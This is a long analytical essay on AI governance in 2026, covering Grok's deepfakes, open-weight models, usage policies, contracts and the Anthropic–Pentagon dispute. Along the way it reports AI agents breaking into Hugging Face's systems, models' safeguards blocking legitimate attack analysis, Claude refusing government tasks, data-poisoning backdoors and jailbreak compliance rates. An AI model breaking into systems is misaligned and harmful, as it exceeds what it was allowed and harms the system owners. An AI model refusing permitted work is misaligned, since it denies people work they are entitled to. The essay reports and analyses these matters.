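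The European Parliament disagreed and got its ban on AI systems that make such images. Lawmakers reached a deal in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the surge. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures, so it can apply to a general chatbot as well as an app built for undressing people. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

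Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works on online sexual abuse, won a binding order against xAI and X sooner than any European regulator did. It had decided that official enforcement was too slow and sued the companies together with a victim-support fund. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that the Amsterdam District Court ordered them on 26 March to stop such content, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply. xAI argued that the users who typed the requests were liable, but the court held that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was the right party to prevent the harm. xAI had also said that its safeguards made such images impossible, but on 9 March Offlimits had used Grok to produce a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph.

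Much later, on 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. SpaceX pointed to its zero-tolerance policy and to the classifiers that screen requests and results.

Most of the burden of changing xAI's default fell on the people in the photographs. They had to find the pictures, ask for their removal and wait, and a charity had to test the product to show that the company's assurances were wrong. They had no contract with xAI over those pictures, and leaving X would not have protected them, since someone else could upload a photograph. It is harder to say whether public authorities had left the matter open. Dutch and British law already prohibited making such images without consent, but it was less clear what a developer had to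 do to prevent them. Michael McNamara, a Member of the European Parliament, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law", according to Euronews (2026). A criminal law against individual users could do little about millions of images in nine days, and during that period xAI's settings influenced what happened more than the law did.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI and xAI could change their defaults because the models ran on computers they controlled. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone switch to it. A government can order a website to delete its copy or punish people for particular uses, but it cannot retrieve the copies already on private machines,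 many of them abroad. If xAI had published the weights of its image model in December, its January restrictions would have affected only people who kept using xAI's own service.

Developers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, have made 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute, a free-market American think tank, wants American companies to release more open models, mainly because of competition. Any firm with servers can sell access to an open model, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of computing. Foster (2025) adds in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that even partly open models can help smaller firms cut costs and build their own skills.

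Open models also free their users from depending on one supplier's judgement. In July 2026 AI agents, later found to be OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, and finished the analysis on its own machines. A company under attack might have waited days for approval to use one of the restricted releases that American developers offer.

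Another benefit is scrutiny, because outsiders can test a downloaded model without asking its developer. By contrast, Schneier and Lie could not check Mythos's rate of false alarms. But published weights do not reveal how a developer trained the model. Foster describes critics who call some releases "open washing" because the companies claim credit for openness while withholding much of what independent researchers would need. As few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a hidden backdoor, according to research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that the Manhattan Institute cites, and a user may never find it.

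The main argument against open release is that a developer cannot undo a misjudgement. US government testers found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This doesn't show that open models must have weak safeguards, since OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study. But even a careful developer can test only the version it publishes, which someone else can retrain the next day.

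Open releases also limit what other developers can achieve by restricting their models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. ENISA waited about that long for access to Mythos. Restricting a model gives defenders more time, but only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one.

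For most models the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since their worst uses are tolerable or already possible by other means. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the developer would need strong evidence before release, because the developer cannot act on anything it learns later. Along these lines, the Manhattan Institute proposes that developers be exempt from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

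### The comparison with ride-hailing

Long before these releases, companies were expanding without waiting for the law to change. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) define the term as building a company around a plan to get the law changed. Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the best-known case. Most large cities required taxis to have scarce licences. Uber started operating anyway, and in San Francisco it reportedly ignored an order to stop. It sometimes cut fares below what it paid drivers, which helped it become "too big to ban" before officials could react.

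When Virginia told Uber to cease operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the licensing agency to leave its drivers alone, according to the draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016). Barry and Pollman argue that this method suits businesses that can expand quickly, reach their users easily and appeal to a mass public. For such a company, a credible promise not to enforce the existing statute is as useful as a new one.

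AI products match the first half of this pattern well. Sora climbed the charts within days, and on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. A chatbot can also reach its users as easily as Uber's app could. But AI video costs more to expand than ordinary software. Altman complained in the same post that people were generating far more than OpenAI had expected and that the company would "have to somehow make money".

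The second half fits badly. Uber asked its passengers to defend a service that they used openly and liked. Few people would write to a legislator to defend the right to make undressed images of a colleague, and the law that followed Grok's release was a ban. OpenAI's opponents could sue without waiting for a city to enforce its licensing rules, and OpenAI gave in before its users had time to organise. There is also little sign that either company planned to change the law. They seem to have released products quickly and dealt with objections afterwards, which has many of the same practical effects but falls outside Pollman and Barry's definition.

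*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) offers a more favourable view of such companies, arguing that their lawbreaking can create "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback". Uber gave voters a working service to judge, and many preferred it to licensed taxis. Sora arguably did something similar for studios, which could see what fans would make before deciding what to allow. The argument is much weaker for Grok, because the feedback came from people whose photographs other users had altered and who, unlike Uber passengers, had not chosen to take part.

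Open-weight models come closest to being impossible to ban, even without loyal users. A city that objected to Uber could still fine its drivers or impound their cars. A legislature that objects to a published model can regulate the companies that host it and the people who misuse it, but copies will stay in circulation.

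## Limits on use: written policies, contracts and technical safeguards

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can limit what people do with it in three main ways. A usage policy applies the same written limits to every customer, a negotiated contract changes the limits for one customer, and a technical safeguard blocks a use as someone attempts it. Anthropic combined all three in Project Glasswing.

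### Usage policies

Companies write their usage policies alone and make them binding through their terms of service. OpenAI, for example, requires users to comply with its usage policies and any other guidelines it makes available. Customers who dislike a rule can switch to another provider but usually cannot negotiate it.

A company's employees also decide what its rules mean. Anthropic's rules on law enforcement used to contain exceptions for back-office tools and data analysis, which sometimes made it hard for customers to tell what they could do. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes simpler wording that left the permitted uses unchanged. OpenAI promises a set process for national security and police work, with recommendations that will become precedents, as in a "common law system". But unlike a common-law judge, who hears both sides and works for neither, OpenAI would be applying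 its own rules to customers whose business it may want.

Companies monitor their services for breaches. Anthropic does so actively and may suspend or end a user's access, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic usage policy*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), since replaced, allowed milder responses, including a warning or a change to a customer's safety settings. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users may appeal to the company, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI usage policies*.

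Monitoring works badly when a provider has promised not to look at its customers' data. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. A few months earlier, the company had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence of a breach. After the reports, it ordered a second review, which examined Microsoft's own business records but not the recordings, because it had promised customers privacy. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the records supported parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

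Microsoft already had the rule, but it took journalists to find the breach. The people on the recordings could not have complained to Microsoft, since they had no contract with it and most presumably didn't know about the storage. The penalty also came late, because the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, according to the Guardian, which also reported that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but may have done little to stop the surveillance itself.

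### Three companies' rules on surveillance

Companies that all restrict surveillance can still differ on what they let police do. OpenAI says customers may "never" use its services for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", which would include matching faces on a live street camera against a database. It also forbids them to use profiling or personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Other uses for law enforcement, intelligence or national security need OpenAI's approval.

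OpenAI's ban on live identification closely resembles one in the EU's AI Act but leaves out the exceptions. As OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* explains, European police may use the technique when it is strictly necessary to find particular missing people or victims of abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life, or to identify suspects in certain crimes. A police force searching for a kidnapped child could therefore comply with the law and still break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI has prohibited, for its own products, a use that elected legislators considered and chose to allow.

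Anthropic's restriction on "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring" is broader but less precise. The company's *Using agents according to our usage policy* adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, may not be used to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent". An employer that tells its staff about the monitoring but doesn't ask for their consent could read those words as either allowing or prohibiting this.

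In May 2024, Microsoft stated that nobody could use its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models, for facial recognition by or for a US police department, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft's earlier terms already barred all users from identifying people by their faces, so the change mainly made the ban explicit for the police.

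Suppose an American detective wants to search last week's security footage for a suspect's face. OpenAI's ban on live identification would not apply, but its ban on facial recognition databases built without consent might. Anthropic's staff would have to decide whether one search counts as biometric monitoring. Azure's rules would prohibit the search solely because the detective works for a US police department.

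### Negotiated contracts

Large customers, especially governments, can negotiate limits that everyone else has to accept. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, explains how this works in the United States in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor must agree and may charge more. An agency that orders through the government's central purchasing schedule inherits the terms negotiated there and has little authority to change them. Agencies have more freedom in a fully negotiated procurement, which they often avoid because it is slow, or in special agreements for research and prototypes.

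Vendor and customer thus write the limits together, and neither can decide alone what they mean. If they disagree, they can use the contract's dispute procedure and eventually go to court, which gives the customer a much better chance of contesting a decision than appealing to the vendor does. Tillipman points out that the vendor can also benefit, even from a clause that merely repeats existing law. An AI company generally could not sue over the constitutional rights of people the government spies on, but it could claim a breach of its own contract.

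A contract clause restricting use helps only if the vendor discovers the breach and is willing to confront an important customer. The people the customer is watching are not parties to the contract and often cannot read it. Contracts can also conflict with technical safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, for instance, permits use for all lawful purposes, but the company claims "full discretion" over the classifiers that might block some of those uses. The published excerpts do not settle whether the permission or the company's discretion prevails.

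### Safeguards and Lessig's argument about code

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software design regulates people much as law does, alongside markets and social norms. *Lex Reformatica* (Katyal, 2022) traces the idea to Joel Reidenberg, who had argued shortly before that a network's design choices can impose rules on its users. The usual comparison is between a speed limit and a speed bump. A driver can break a speed limit in an emergency and explain why to a police officer or a judge, but a speed bump slows every vehicle, including an ambulance, whatever the driver's reason for hurrying.

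A company enforces a usage policy or contract after the customer has acted, whereas a technical safeguard can block the conduct before it happens. The developer decides what the safeguard should block, and software applies that decision to each request, detecting a breach and penalising it in one step with a refusal. This can prevent harm that no later penalty would undo, but it also blocks legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its own systems.

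Unlike a speed bump, a model trained to refuse will sometimes comply when the user gives a reason. This helps a nurse asking about a lethal dose, but it also helps someone who falsely claims to be a nurse. A separate classifier is harder to sway this way, but it still estimates what a request is for and is sometimes wrong. Programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak partly solve this by letting users make their case in advance and loosening the filters for those approved, while everyone else gets the default. Katyal warns that technical rules that develop without close legal regulation can flourish at the expense of privacy, equality and due process. Due process is the obvious worry here, because a refusal seldom comes with a reason or a way to object.

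In October 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. Several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. Regulators were asking questions, and two US senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, but no law yet required the change. California had recently passed an act on companion chatbots that required reminders to take breaks and a protocol for suicidal users, but it allowed minors to keep chatting.

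Character.AI enforced its rule by combining its own age-estimation model with outside identity checks, so adults whom the model mistook for children could prove their age. A 16-year-old who had used the service harmlessly for a year had no similar way to regain access to the feature, although the company apologised to its teenage users for removing it. The blanket rule seems defensible, since the harm could be fatal and the company could hardly assess each teenager's conversations. However, it has less force than a public rule because the teenagers were customers who could switch to another chatbot, which also limits how many of them it protects.

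### From the developer to the end user

Many people use a model through other companies' products, and a restriction can change at each step. In the police facial recognition example, a company that sells software for searching video evidence might build it on an OpenAI model rented through Azure. OpenAI bans live identification, and Microsoft tightens that ban for US police departments and adds duties for the software company. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires customers to put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, and to detect fraudulent users. The software company then has to build those limits into its product and contracts. The detective who uses the software may never have seen OpenAI's or Microsoft's terms.

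The companies in this chain know different things about how the AI is used. OpenAI and Microsoft know what their rules were meant to prevent, but they may not know who is sending a request. The software company knows that its customer is a police department but may not know what an officer does with a match. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new chapters in the company's internal standard that separate the duties of developers from those of deployers. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility itself.

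Developers try to apply their rules even to people who use their models through other companies. Anthropic's policy covers customers of cloud providers and people who use other companies' products built on Claude, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. But it requires human oversight of high-risk uses, such as legal, financial and employment decisions, only when the output is consumer-facing, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. A chatbot that gives loan advice to a bank's customers would need that oversight, but a tool that summarises loan applications for the bank's staff apparently would not, although it could affect the same people.

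Customers can also miss a restriction when they rely on an outdated copy of a policy. Databricks, a data platform that gives its customers access to OpenAI's models, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. The copy dates from November 2025 and requires approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". By June 2026, OpenAI's own page also required approval for law enforcement, so a police contractor who relied on the Databricks copy would not have known to ask for it.

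### Rules that deployers write

Deployers add their own rules, and some are stricter than anything the developer requires. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking and defence to underwater robotics. Regulated organisations took many of their rules from regulators and standards bodies. Companies that sold software services and had no outside regulator had to "invent governance internally". One had set up a centre of excellence to work out its methods, while another knew it needed constant checks on AI output but had not yet made them systematic.

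The manager of a national government's digital platform told researchers that it had no AI policies or real legislation, "like a wild west". About 94% of the development staff were using generative AI every day. The team made its own rule that a language model must never receive citizens' raw personal data, and enforced it with software that masks the data first. This is a safeguard in Lessig's sense, because a careless employee cannot expose data to the model that the software has already masked. A retail bank relied on a written rule that a human must remain involved in every AI system, but its employees copied AI-generated material into their work without recording its source, which made the rule harder to check.

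Deployers don't always follow their own procedures. A consultant described engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the vehicle strayed off course until its fail-safe shut it down. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, and most were senior people describing their own organisations. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of rules deployers invent, but much weaker evidence of how well those rules work.

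*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that deployers should have the last word on what an AI system does in their own organisations. It would leave developers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because they see dangerous capabilities first. If an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, for example, the developer cannot know whether the client has approved that firm or whether the address is someone's personal account. The organisation sending the file can find out. Giving the developer the final decision would create what Wang calls "authority without consequence", because the organisation would have to answer for a mistake.

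One objection is that deployers vary greatly in competence, so uniform rules from the developer would leave fewer of them with weak safeguards. Wang replies that developers can set a minimum standard, but that no uniform rule can determine whether a particular bank transfer had the right approvals. His reply is convincing for ordinary business decisions, even though he is also promoting his own system for approving and recording what AI agents do.

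The argument is weaker where the deployer does not bear the consequences. If an agent breaks a company's payment system, the company loses money, so it has a strong reason to be careful. When Unit 8200 stored intercepted calls, the consequences fell on the people whose calls it had recorded. Job applicants rejected by an employer's AI also bear the consequences, though anti-discrimination law gives them some protection. Deployers should probably have the final say over actions that would mainly harm themselves. For actions that mainly harm outsiders, a limit set by the developer or cloud provider may be the only check when no law applies, and it is worth keeping even if the company that sets it knows less about the circumstances than the deployer does.

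### Microsoft's draft code for its models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. The code describes how the models should behave, whereas a usage policy tells customers what they may do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, compared the code to a constitution and said the company would use it in training, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. If that training works, the code will act as a technical safeguard as well as a written policy. Anthropic has had a constitution for Claude for years.

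The code ranks above the policies of operators, Microsoft's word for deployers, and those policies rank above users' instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists limits that neither operators nor users can override, including bans on helping with weapons, offensive cyberattacks and "unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians". Microsoft enforced a similar rule against the Israeli unit by switching off services after the surveillance had taken place. A model trained on the code should refuse such work when asked, but it would have no control over recordings kept in ordinary cloud storage. Microsoft also acknowledges that some authorised organisations, including some in public safety and national security, may need capabilities beyond the ordinary settings. The effect of the surveillance ban may depend on how Microsoft handles requests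 from these organisations.

To keep humans in control, other provisions require a model to accept correction and shutdown, stop when its authorisation expires and never hide its actions from auditors. It must fail at a task rather than violate the code to complete it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A deployer's support staff might easily mistake such a refusal for a fault.

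Microsoft invited public comments on its draft code of conduct for six weeks and asked, among other things, where the language was too loose to evaluate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. That gives outsiders more say than most usage policies do, though Microsoft alone decides which comments to accept. The company had not yet trained any model on the draft, and it planned a revised version late in the year to guide development from 2027.

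Microsoft is also preparing tests of 15 basic behaviours, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One test checks whether a model told to stop transferring files does so without reversing the completed transfers on its own initiative. The published examples are artificial conversations produced by one of Microsoft's models. Microsoft concedes that some of the behaviours may conflict with one another.

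Microsoft's AI code of conduct covers less than its tone suggests. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code leaves laws and contracts unchanged, makes operators responsible for using the models appropriately and does not cover other developers' models that Microsoft hosts. One of Microsoft's own MAI models is built into GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, which also offers models from other companies. A programmer who switches models within Copilot may therefore lose the code's protection, so a deployer that wants to rely on the code has to find out which model runs each feature.

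## The dispute over military use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed more than Anthropic's ordinary usage policy but still prohibited some uses. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would no longer accept the last two prohibitions. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business. Two federal courts have since reached different rulings on that attempt.

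### From agreement to ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agree on. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work. It was allowed to use them for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. With both exclusions in place, the Pentagon also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

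In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows, whatever the vendor's own policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic's main worry was that existing law did not address what AI had made possible. For example, an agency that lawfully holds millions of separate records about Americans could use a model to read them all, though it could never employ enough analysts to do so.

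On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand a general policy. His strategy memo required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" term within 180 days. As Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. That wording seems to cover refusals built into a model as well as limits written into a contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, later proposed a similar clause.

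Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture, and Pentagon officials then doubted whether they could depend on the model. The concerns seem to have been one remark by an Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

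Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later decided the California case, thought the two threats inconsistent because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

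Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, the immediate dispute was over whether a supplier could prohibit these uses, which the Pentagon had no plans for.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work that had nothing to do with defence.

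The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. For the older one he relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day the notices reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The deal fell through. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in their work for it.

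### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it had negotiated in a few days. According to Tillipman, the agreement's published language permits any lawful use and refers to existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and intelligence oversight. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some ChatGPT users started a boycott. Sam Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March he posted amendments to the agreement on X.

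Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A preamble describes this limit as "consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

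The two companies wanted similar limits but designed them differently. Anthropic named two forbidden uses and wanted to keep the power to enforce the ban. OpenAI's agreement defines its limits through laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets. If government lawyers concluded that a new programme for analysing Americans' phone records was legal, their opinion would probably decide whether OpenAI's terms allowed it, at least while the programme was running. The programme could still breach Anthropic's terms, because the ban on mass surveillance did not depend on the lawyers' opinion.

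The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could simply reinforce the ban by noting that the law also forbids such surveillance. Or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case OpenAI gained little beyond the right to claim breach of contract. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which might offer some protection if Congress or the Pentagon loosened them. But outsiders can't tell how that works without the full text, and the government could still change how it interprets the existing laws.

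The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. An analyst might ask the system to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and receive detailed profiles of several hundred Americans. Because the analyst did not set out to watch those Americans, the Pentagon could hold the profiles and still say it had conducted no intentional domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that the qualifier could negate the whole prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or requires special handling for them, and the published wording does neither.

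### Enforcement and remedies

Anthropic's ban was more firmly worded than OpenAI's restrictions, but Anthropic had little means of enforcing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the ban was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. OpenAI kept more technical control, at least on paper. It says that it provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers itself and has security-cleared staff involved. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

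How well OpenAI's safeguards can block military uses depends partly on what the Pentagon will tolerate. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful use, the Pentagon would probably object, judging by Hegseth's memo. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

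If a safeguard fails, or the vendor never had one, the vendor's remedies come late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and bring a claim afterwards, and any award is usually money. Anthropic's July agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract outside the main procurement rules. The standard disputes law does not cover these agreements, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. Much of the military's use of Claude ran through a system made by Palantir, whose contracts may have given Anthropic different rights.

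A vendor can try to end the contract, but by then the government has already used the system in the way the vendor objected to. Damages awarded months later would not help a person the military had already watched or attacked. In wartime, ending the contract may not even stop the use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily during the war with Iran that the administration would use its powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement if Anthropic told them to stop.

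### Two rulings under two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) sends challenges to designations made under it straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the other designation in the district court in San Francisco.

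Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the D.C. Circuit weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement "during an active military conflict", and decided for the government.

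The final rulings came in August and September. The table uses Lin's order for the August ruling, and accounts in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* for the September one.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
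| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
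| Notice | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Notice afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had reason to act quickly |
| Procedural failings | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the designation in force |

Lin held that the older statute concerns covert attacks on military systems, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. She also found the government's evidence very thin. Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down mid-operation had no technical basis, and the government dropped it during the case. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. At a July hearing, its lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate (Fortune, 2026). But the Pentagon and its cloud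 providers test each new Claude model before installing it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

The procedure was also a problem. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth said only that none was reasonably available. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected one of the company's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

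The courts considered much of the same history but drew different conclusions about why the government acted. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance" and to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. The D.C. Circuit responded that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the continued negotiations suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to punish the company publicly before making a deal.

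The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit on the narrow question, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term before Amodei issued his refusal. It explains the wider measures much less well. A disagreement about weapons and surveillance gave no obvious reason for the Treasury to stop using Claude, or for a defence contractor to stop using it in unrelated commercial work. The order to contractors looks more like punishment than caution. That order was also not before the D.C. Circuit, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

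### Training as manipulation

Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit mainly because of how the court interpreted the word "manipulate" in the statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, since that controls how the product works. Katsas wrote that such manipulation was a "certainty", not merely a risk. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant because the statute concerns what a supplier does to its product, not its motives.

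The majority also thought the danger was real. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks that Claude had already refused to perform for government users. The refusals that Lin's order describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them.

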